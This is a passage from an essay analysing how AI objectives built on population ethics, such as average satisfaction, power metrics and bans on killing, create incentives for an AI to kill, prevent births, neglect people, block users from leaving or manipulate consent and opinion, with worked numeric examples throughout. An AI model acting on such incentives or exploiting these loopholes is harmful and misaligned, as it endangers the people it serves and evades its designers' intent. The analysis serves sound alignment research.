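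Hibbard also considers removing people from the list only after they have actually died. The AI would still count a death as zero when comparing plans, so it would have no extra reason to kill. He prefers to keep the dead on the list because removing them would change the AI's score in a way that its plans ignore. The AI might then try to prevent the change. For a plain average the difference seems small. If one of ten people has died, dividing by nine instead of ten doesn't affect which plan scores highest.

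Keeping the dead in the average at zero also weakens the filter. Suppose two of the ten people at 0.7 die, and the AI creates three people who are delighted with everything and score 1. With the dead counted at zero, the later average is about 0.66, which is below 0.7, so the action passes. If the dead were left out, the later average would be about 0.78 and the filter would catch the action.

How newcomers join also matters. The next table shows how much the AI's average changes, with the dead counted as zero, if it prevents the tenth person's birth or kills them later.

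| When the tenth person joins the list | Prevent birth, AI decides all shares | Kill later, AI decides all shares | Prevent birth, 2 units guaranteed | Kill later, 2 units guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | +0.111 | +0.111 |
| At birth, and the AI plans with the longer list | +0.075 | −0.025 | +0.15 | +0.05 |
| At birth, but the AI makes each choice with the list as it stands | 0 | −0.025 | +0.111 | +0.05 |

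The bottom row is the best of the three because it protects the tenth person after birth as well as the middle row does and gives the AI less reason to prevent the birth. Before the birth, it works like presentism, so the AI still has no reason to care how the new person's life will go.

### When the living rate their own deaths

These tests simplify Hibbard's design. His AI asks people who are alive now to rate possible futures, including ones in which they will be dead. The score of zero applies only to people already dead when the AI collects the ratings.

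A person may rate a future without them above zero. Suppose the tenth person, at 0.5 in the variant, would give 0.2 to a future in which they are dead but their family is doing well. Killing them then raises the average from 0.85 to 0.92, rather than to the 0.9 it would reach if they gave that future zero. A person who cares about others is therefore less protected than one who cares only about staying alive.

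However, if the other nine disapprove of the killing and each rates that future more than about 0.06 lower as a result, the killing no longer raises the score. A score based only on how satisfied people are would not reflect this disapproval if the nine never found out about the killing. The ratings from Hibbard's raters might not reflect it either, because the raters explore a predicted world over a short interval at its end and could notice that the tenth person is gone without learning why.

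For young children and others who can't judge for themselves, the AI consults models of their parents or guardians. How well the list protects a child then depends on how well those adults understand what the child's life is like.

### Why the worst-off rule is harder to repair

Hibbard considers replacing the average with the lowest rating on the list and finds that no score for the dead works well. Suppose three people have ratings of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, and the person with the 0.1 rating has an incurable illness.

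- If the dead count as zero, the lowest rating will soon be 0 whatever the AI does, so it has no reason to help the other two.
- If the dead keep their last rating, the lowest can never rise above 0.1, and the AI again has no reason to help.
- If the AI removes the dead, or gives them a higher rating than they had, it gains by killing the person at 0.1.

In a large population someone is always dying, so an AI that gave the dead a score of zero would get stuck almost immediately. A living person whom nothing can satisfy causes the same problem.

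Under leximin, the AI would have a reason to act again. If the dead person is at 0 in every option, the AI goes on to help the person at 0.6. It would never gain by killing anyone on the list whose score was above zero. But it would put delaying a death ahead of everything else. It would keep one person alive at 0.01 and leave two others at 0.1 rather than let that person die and bring the others to 1.0.

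Hibbard's compromise is to average the ratings after giving extra weight to low ones. If the weighting uses square roots and the list of people is fixed, this works like the sum of square roots. It protects the tenth person from being killed if the law guarantees them 2 units, but not if it guarantees all 4.

### People who leave alive

Zero is a bad way to score someone who has left but is still alive. Suppose the tenth person leaves for another service that raises them from 0.25 to 0.6. If the AI counts them as zero, its average falls from 0.925 to 0.9 even though nobody is worse off. The AI therefore has a reason to stop people from leaving, even those who would be better off elsewhere.

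If the AI enters their last recorded satisfaction instead, the average stays at 0.925 whether they are now thriving or miserable. Dropping them raises it to 1.0, which rewards the AI for user attrition. Only entering their actual satisfaction gives the right incentive, because the average is then 0.96 if they end up at 0.6 and 0.91 if they end up at 0.1.

Someone has to keep measuring satisfaction, though, and people who leave a service may not want it to follow them. Hibbard admits that his design is very intrusive. He suggests that people could consent to being modelled in return for having their values represented. That seems fair, but anyone who refuses is left off the list, and the AI's objective then gives it no reason to help them. An AI that could influence who consented might also raise its average by discouraging the people who are hardest to satisfy from consenting.

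### Scoring power instead of satisfaction

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proposes that an AI should increase people's power, meaning their ability to attain many possible goals. The AI measures a person's power without trying to find out what they actually want. For each goal the person might have, it estimates the probability that they would attain it if they tried, with a discount for delay. It then squares these probabilities, adds them up and takes the logarithm to base 2.

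The result is the person's power, I, in bits. Someone who can attain any one of eight goals for certain has 3 bits, someone with two such goals has 1 bit, and someone with only one has 0 bits. Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to reliable success, so four goals that each have a 50% chance of success also come to 0 bits. The exponent doesn't have to be 2, but Heitzig and Potham think 2 is a natural choice.

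This objective doesn't count people's tastes, so expensive tastes don't make a person harder to serve, but an illness or disability that prevents them from attaining many goals does. The question is then whether the AI gains by removing people with little power.

The formula for a whole population is:

**P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)**

The sum covers everyone, and ξ is a positive number that sets how much extra weight the least powerful people get. Each person adds less to the sum as their power grows. For example, if ξ is 1 and there are two people, the one with 3 bits of power adds 1/8 and the one with 1 bit adds 1/2. The sum is 0.625, so P is about 0.68.

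Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from a list of axioms. One of them, "Disempowerment Focus", requires that adding an infinitely powerful person leaves P unchanged. Adding anyone with finite power increases the sum, which lowers P if nobody else is affected. Even someone with 10 bits of power, who can choose among 1,024 goals, lowers P slightly. If everyone has the same power, doubling the population lowers P by 1. When ξ is 1, this is as bad as halving the number of goals each person can attain.

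This resembles the shortfall rule, except that a person left out of the sum counts as having unlimited power instead of being completely satisfied. If the AI drops the person with 1 bit from the sum, P rises from 0.68 to 3. If it drops everybody, the sum is zero and P is infinite.

Whether the AI gains by preventing a birth depends partly on how much the parents lose when they can't choose. Suppose two people have 3 bits each, 1 of which comes from being able to choose whether to have a child. If the AI takes that choice away, they have 2 bits each and P is 1. If they keep the choice and have a child with 3 bits, P is about 1.4, so the AI loses by interfering. If the child has only 1 bit, P is about 0.4, so the AI gains by interfering. A newborn can attain hardly anything alone, so at first every child would be closer to the 1-bit case.

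### A dead person's power

The 2026 paper does not set a score for people who have died, either in its main text or in its appendices. One appendix includes an alternative formula that lets the AI account for life expectancy when it weighs a person's future power. Another appendix gives 0 bits to a person whose actions make no difference because the outcome is certain anyway, so 0 bits is a reasonable score for the dead if they stay in the sum.

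In the two-person example, killing the weaker person then lowers P from 0.68 to −0.17, and P would stay below 0 however powerful the survivor became. Heitzig and Potham prove a general version of this protection. With ξ at 1, no gain to one other person who has 1 bit can offset taking someone from 1 bit to 0. With ξ at 3, even gains to seven such people can't offset it.

Killing someone can still raise P if enough other people benefit. Suppose four people have 1 bit each, and killing one would give the other three 3 bits each. The killing would raise P from −1 to about −0.46 if ξ is 1, but lower it from 1 to about −0.01 if ξ is 3. By raising ξ, a designer can therefore make this objective protect people on a fixed list much better than Hibbard's average does.

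A dead person might even score below zero. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), an earlier version of the proposal, notes that someone with no influence has 0 bits of power in a deterministic world but can have negative power in a random one. If eight outcomes are equally likely whatever the person does, their power is −3 bits. Counting the dead person this way would lower P in the two-person example to about −3, so the AI would lose far more by killing.

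This protection depends on keeping the dead in the sum and on counting moments after everyone has died. To score a whole future, the AI adds up a penalty for each moment. The penalty is zero only if people's power is infinite, so each additional moment otherwise lowers the score. If the remaining settings are at 1 and the AI hardly discounts the future, one person with 3 bits gives a score of 3 for a future of one moment and about 2 for a future of two such moments. If the count stopped when humanity died out, the AI could improve its score by causing extinction sooner.

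Heitzig and Potham leave population ethics open. In 2025 they wrote that issues with population ethics and with identifying who counts as human might arise in very large contexts, and in 2026 they wrote that this is likely. The arithmetic suggests that these issues arise with only two people, as soon as the AI can affect whether one of them exists. The 2025 paper tested the approach in a small simulated grid, where in all five training runs the AI learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and move out of a person's way. The grid had only one person, and the AI couldn't remove them or create others.

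The designer could instead adopt an axiom that adding a person with 0 bits of power, rather than infinite power, makes no difference to the objective. This would change how the objective treats newcomers but not how it ranks outcomes for a fixed population. The designer could then score each person at 1 − 2^(−ξI) and add up the scores. With ξ at 1, the people with 3 bits and 1 bit score 0.875 and 0.5, for a sum of 1.375. The sum falls to 0.875 whether the weaker person is dropped from the count or counted as dead at 0 bits, so the AI no longer gains by removing a person from the count.

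This score leads to a version of the Repugnant Conclusion. A person with 0.01 bits, who has almost no choice about anything, adds about 0.007 to the score. An AI maximising it would choose 127 such people over one person with 3 bits.

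## Forbidding removal without changing the score

All of these repairs change what the AI tries to maximise. A designer could instead keep the same score and add a rule against killing, so that the AI chooses the highest-scoring plan that kills nobody.

### The rule and the lightning strike

*Value and population size* (Hurka 1983) proposed that adding people is worth more when the population is small than when it is large. One objection was that a rule like this might require killing people whose lives are good but below average. Hurka replied that we shouldn't expect a rule for valuing populations to be the whole of morality. In his view, other principles forbid killing existing people, so a population rule should be tested only on cases where the population might grow. Nozick had treated the need for such additional principles as a weakness of utilitarianism, but Hurka thinks any acceptable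 theory includes them.

Chappell quotes and rejects this reply in *Killing and Average Utility*. Chappell argues that if the deaths would be good and only a rule stops us from causing them, we ought to be "hoping for some well-placed lightning strikes". But those deaths would be bad even though no one had broken a rule, so Chappell concludes that the valuation itself is wrong and moves to the whole-life average.

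Hurka could answer that his population rule doesn't cover a death by lightning, because it applies only to births. But then he needs something else to explain why the death is bad, and a rule about what people may do can't explain that. Chappell seems to be right about the valuation, but Hurka is still right that a better valuation doesn't replace the rule. When the law guarantees the tenth person 2 units, killing them at 40 raises the whole-life average from 68 to 70, and only a ban would stop an AI from doing it.

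The next table compares the two remedies for a person who is below average.

| What happens | Momentary average with a ban on killing | Whole-life average without a ban |
|---|---|---|
| The AI kills the person and nobody else gains | Ban forbids it | Score falls |
| The AI kills the person and others gain more than the victim loses | Ban forbids it | Score rises |
| The AI lets the person die and nobody else gains | Ban allows it, score rises | Score falls |
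| The AI prevents the person's birth | Ban allows it, score rises | Score rises |
| The AI drops the person from its records | Ban allows it, score rises | Score rises |

The two remedies together cover the first three rows but not the last two. The fourth row includes the case Hurka described in 1982, in which the climate changes and a whole-life average favours letting humanity die out, which can happen without anyone being killed.

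### What bystanders should hope for

Chappell later used the lightning point to argue against constraints in general. *The Cost of Constraints* (2021), a draft excerpt, describes a case in which five murderers are each about to kill someone. A sixth person, Protagonist, could stop them all by killing one innocent person. Chappell argues that anyone who thinks this killing would be wrong should also prefer that Protagonist not do it, and so should prefer the five murders to the one killing that would prevent them.

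Now suppose Protagonist kills the innocent person but fails to prevent the five murders, so six people die. This is surely far worse than if the attempt had succeeded. But it is no worse than six murders committed for fun, which are only one murder worse than five. Since the successful attempt has to rank below the five murders, and the failed one can't rank below the six, success and failure differ by less than one murder, even though five lives depend on the outcome. Chappell (2022) concludes in *Preference and Prevention* that we can't accept constraints and also take violations of them seriously. The journal Free & Equal (2025) has since announced the finished article.

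Kieran Setiya, who accepts constraints against killing, holds that the damage is done once the five can be saved only by wrongly killing someone else. Chappell replies that, on this view, saving the five hardly matters. Setiya has also tried to build constraints into a valuation that is the same for everyone, but *Setiya on Consequentialism and Constraints* (2021) argues that this fails to capture some features of constraints.

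A reader named Angra gives a simpler reply in the comments on Chappell's post. Angra says that how bad a situation is is separate from how much wrongdoing it contains, so the killing that saves five can be wrong and still leave things better. Chappell answers that if everyone rightly hopes Protagonist will kill, it is hard to see why Protagonist should care that doing so is wrong.

Angra's position resembles the design of an AI that is banned from removing people. The AI's score ranks outcomes, while the ban limits its actions, and the two can conflict. Even if the AI always obeys the ban, its score still rises whenever someone with below-average wellbeing dies of other causes.

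### What a ban on killing leaves open

*Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) describes one way to build this kind of system, in which the AI maximises a single reward subject to a rule written in formal logic. Developers of language models also use bans, though not necessarily in this form. Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI ‘constitution’* (2026) reports that Anthropic's guiding document forbids its model Claude to "kill or disempower" humanity. Anthropic says such hard constraints make a model's actions more predictable and easier to test, but also says rules can work badly in situations nobody anticipated.

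*Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) describes a simulation in which each rescue agent had an assigned victim but could also save others it came across. One agent maximised utility but was banned from entering hazardous areas. It never broke the ban, and it rescued more victims than an agent that only maximised utility or one that only followed the rule. But it completed relatively few of its assigned rescues, because the ban still allowed it to abandon its victim when another rescue scored higher.

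A ban on killing leaves an AI at least four ways to gain from removal or neglect. A designer could widen the ban to cover each of them, but the wider ban would also forbid some ordinary and useful acts.

| What the ban leaves open | What a wider rule would have to mention | Legitimate acts it could also forbid |
|---|---|---|
| Discouraging births | Anything that makes a birth less likely | Offering contraception, or saying honestly what raising a child costs |
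| Failing to prevent deaths | Omissions, and how much effort the AI owes each person | Respecting a patient's refusal of treatment |
| Neglect | A minimum level of service | Rationing during a shortage |
| Redefining who belongs | Any change to the list of people who count | Letting users leave, or deleting their records when they ask |

A rule against preventing births could still allow contraception if it forbade only acts by which the AI aims to prevent births. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) includes a sample AI rulebook that similarly distinguishes between intending a harm and merely foreseeing it. But it isn't obvious how to tell what an AI intends. One test would be whether the AI would choose the same plan if its score gave it no credit for the person's absence. This test requires a second score that doesn't reward removal, and a designer who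 had one could use it instead of the first.

A ban on removing people doesn't require the AI to save them. Suppose nine people have a satisfaction of 0.9 and a tenth, at 0.5, has a heart attack. The AI could call an ambulance with almost no effort, but the average stays at 0.86 if the tenth person survives and rises to 0.9 if they die. A duty to rescue would require the call, but it needs a limit, or the AI would use all its resources to delay deaths. Requiring the same effort for everyone, however satisfied they are, would at least stop the AI from being slower to help the tenth person.

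**Neglect.** A guaranteed minimum level of service can be impossible to provide. If everyone must be at 0.5 or above, the tenth person in the original example needs 2 units and the other nine need 4.5 between them. The AI has only 5 units to share, so it has to break the rule for somebody. The guarantee also raises the reward for removal, which could give the AI more incentive to exploit any gaps in the other rules.

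A rule could let the AI remove people only when they ask to leave. The AI would then have a reason to make the least satisfied people want to ask.

### When the rule itself discourages births

D'Alessandro argues in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* that forbidding all serious harm, rather than a list of particular acts, can make matters worse. Many philosophers who believe in moral constraints think that causing a harm needs far more justification than failing to provide a benefit of the same size. Creating a person causes all the pains in that person's life as well as the pleasures, so a rule based on this view forbids having a child unless the pleasures greatly exceed the pains.

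Suppose a rule allows a harm only when the benefits are at least ten times as large. A life with 60 units of good and 20 of bad fails this test. D'Alessandro considers giving harms only twice the weight of benefits. That life then passes, but the life of someone harder to satisfy, with 30 units of good and 20 of bad, still fails. A rule meant to stop the AI from removing people would therefore give it a new reason to prevent such people from being born. D'Alessandro adds that the closer the ratio gets to one, the more the rule resembles ordinary weighing of consequences.

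An AI with such a rule might only refuse to take part in births itself. But if it wanted people to follow the rule too, it could try to persuade them not to have children. D'Alessandro thinks any version of the theory would probably permit this. A very persuasive AI might need to convince only a few leaders. D'Alessandro regards extinction by this means as a catastrophe, even if people had in some sense agreed to it.

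Even a narrow ban on killing needs a limit on how much risk is allowed. Almost every act has some chance of causing a death, so forbidding any risk would leave the AI unable to act. But any limit the designer sets above zero is arbitrary, and it doesn't rank forbidden acts when the AI has to choose one. D'Alessandro gives the example of a forced choice between a thousand deaths and human extinction.

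A score that rewards deaths makes this problem worse. Suppose the ban allows any act with less than a one in 10,000 chance of killing someone, and the AI makes 10,000 decisions a day. If most of them came close to the limit, about one person would die every day without the AI ever breaking the rule. An AI would usually stay far below the limit if deaths lowered its score, but one that gained from the deaths of below-average people would have a reason to go right up to it.

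Limiting the total risk over a long period would help, but it might rule out too many plans. *Bounded Morality* (2026) treats rules as filters on the plans an AI may choose, and requires a plan to satisfy them at every moment it covers. As plans get longer or affect more people, the set of permitted plans shrinks and can collapse.

### An AI that isn't sure which outcome is better

Eckersley would change the maximising instead, by making the objective uncertain. He describes two ways of doing this.

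In the first, the AI can judge that one outcome is better, that two are equally good, or that it can't compare them. Leaving one pair of outcomes uncompared isn't enough to avoid the impossibility theorems. In the earlier two-step argument from ten people at 1.0 to 1,000 people at 0.02, an AI that accepts both steps has to rank the last population above the first, so it can't be unsure about that comparison alone. Eckersley proves that at least two of the principles in any such cycle must become uncertain.

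In the second, the AI gives a probability that one outcome is better than the other. Eckersley shows that in a cycle of n comparisons, at least one principle has a chance of 1/n or more of being violated. The example has three comparisons, counting the one that rejects the Repugnant Conclusion, so that chance is at least one in three.

An AI that is undecided between actions could do nothing, ask a human, choose at random or look for a clearly better option. For the second version, Eckersley also suggests that the AI take the action most likely to be best if it beats the next one by some margin, and otherwise ask for supervision.

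In the original example, three of the seven rules compared earlier give a higher score with the tenth person and four give a higher score without. If the AI thinks each rule is equally likely to be right, it is 57% confident that preventing the birth is better. It would then ask a human if the required margin were 20 percentage points, but prevent the birth if there were no required margin. The result also depends on which rules the designer includes, since adding another kind of average would make the AI more confident that preventing the birth is better.

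Uncertainty between objectives doesn't help when they agree. When the law guarantees the tenth person 2 units, removal raises both the total and the average, so an AI that is unsure only between those two is certain that removal is better. Doing nothing isn't always safe either. In the heart-attack case, calling the ambulance gives a higher total and waiting gives a higher average, so an AI that stays undecided has in effect waited. Eckersley accepts that these decision rules will sometimes violate a principle, at least by inaction.

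He ends by conjecturing that powerful agents that are certain of their open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower others, and that agents with uncertain objectives won't, unless the others threaten a wide range of possible objectives. He reasons that an agent that isn't sure what is best will tolerate other people's choices more readily. That is plausible, but it concerns people who might get in the AI's way, and the tenth person lowers the average even without resisting.

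### Letting present people judge the whole change

*Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (Aliman and Kester, 2019) discusses an AI told to make everyone flourish. It could kill everybody, or carry out a secret genocide until the few people left all flourish. Aliman and Kester think a better definition of flourishing would not prevent this, because the mistake is to score only how people will feel afterwards and ignore that the people setting the goal would be horrified by the plan.

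Their alternative, augmented utilitarianism, scores the whole transition, from the starting point through the action to the outcome. People alive now imagine the transition or experience a simulation of it, perhaps in virtual reality, and the score reflects how it affects them. Society updates the objective as its knowledge and values change.

This fills a gap in Hibbard's design, whose raters may not learn how a predicted world came about. If the simulation includes the killing, keeping it secret from the survivors no longer helps the AI. Suppose ten people would give the present arrangement an average rating of 0.85, and the AI considers a plan to kill one of them, who rates the plan 0. The plan scores higher only if the other nine, after watching the killing, rate it above about 0.94 on average. Most people would rate it far lower, so the approach can remove the reward for a killing like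 this.

Aliman and Kester also argue that the impossibility theorems don't apply to rankings of this kind, because the theorems assume a single ranking of populations and these rankings depend on who is judging and where they start. For example, most people today would reject the Repugnant Conclusion's move to a huge population, but people already in that population might be just as appalled by the reverse move, which could involve genocide or letting most of humanity die out.

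That makes the protection only as good as the judges. If most people despise a minority, they might rate its disappearance highly, and an AI that can influence opinion could gain by making them less squeamish before the next update. Aliman and Kester accept that nobody can collect ratings of every possible future, so the score will always be an approximation. The protection is weakest for births, because many people might feel comfortable watching a future in which fewer children with expensive needs are born, and those children can't take part in the simulation.
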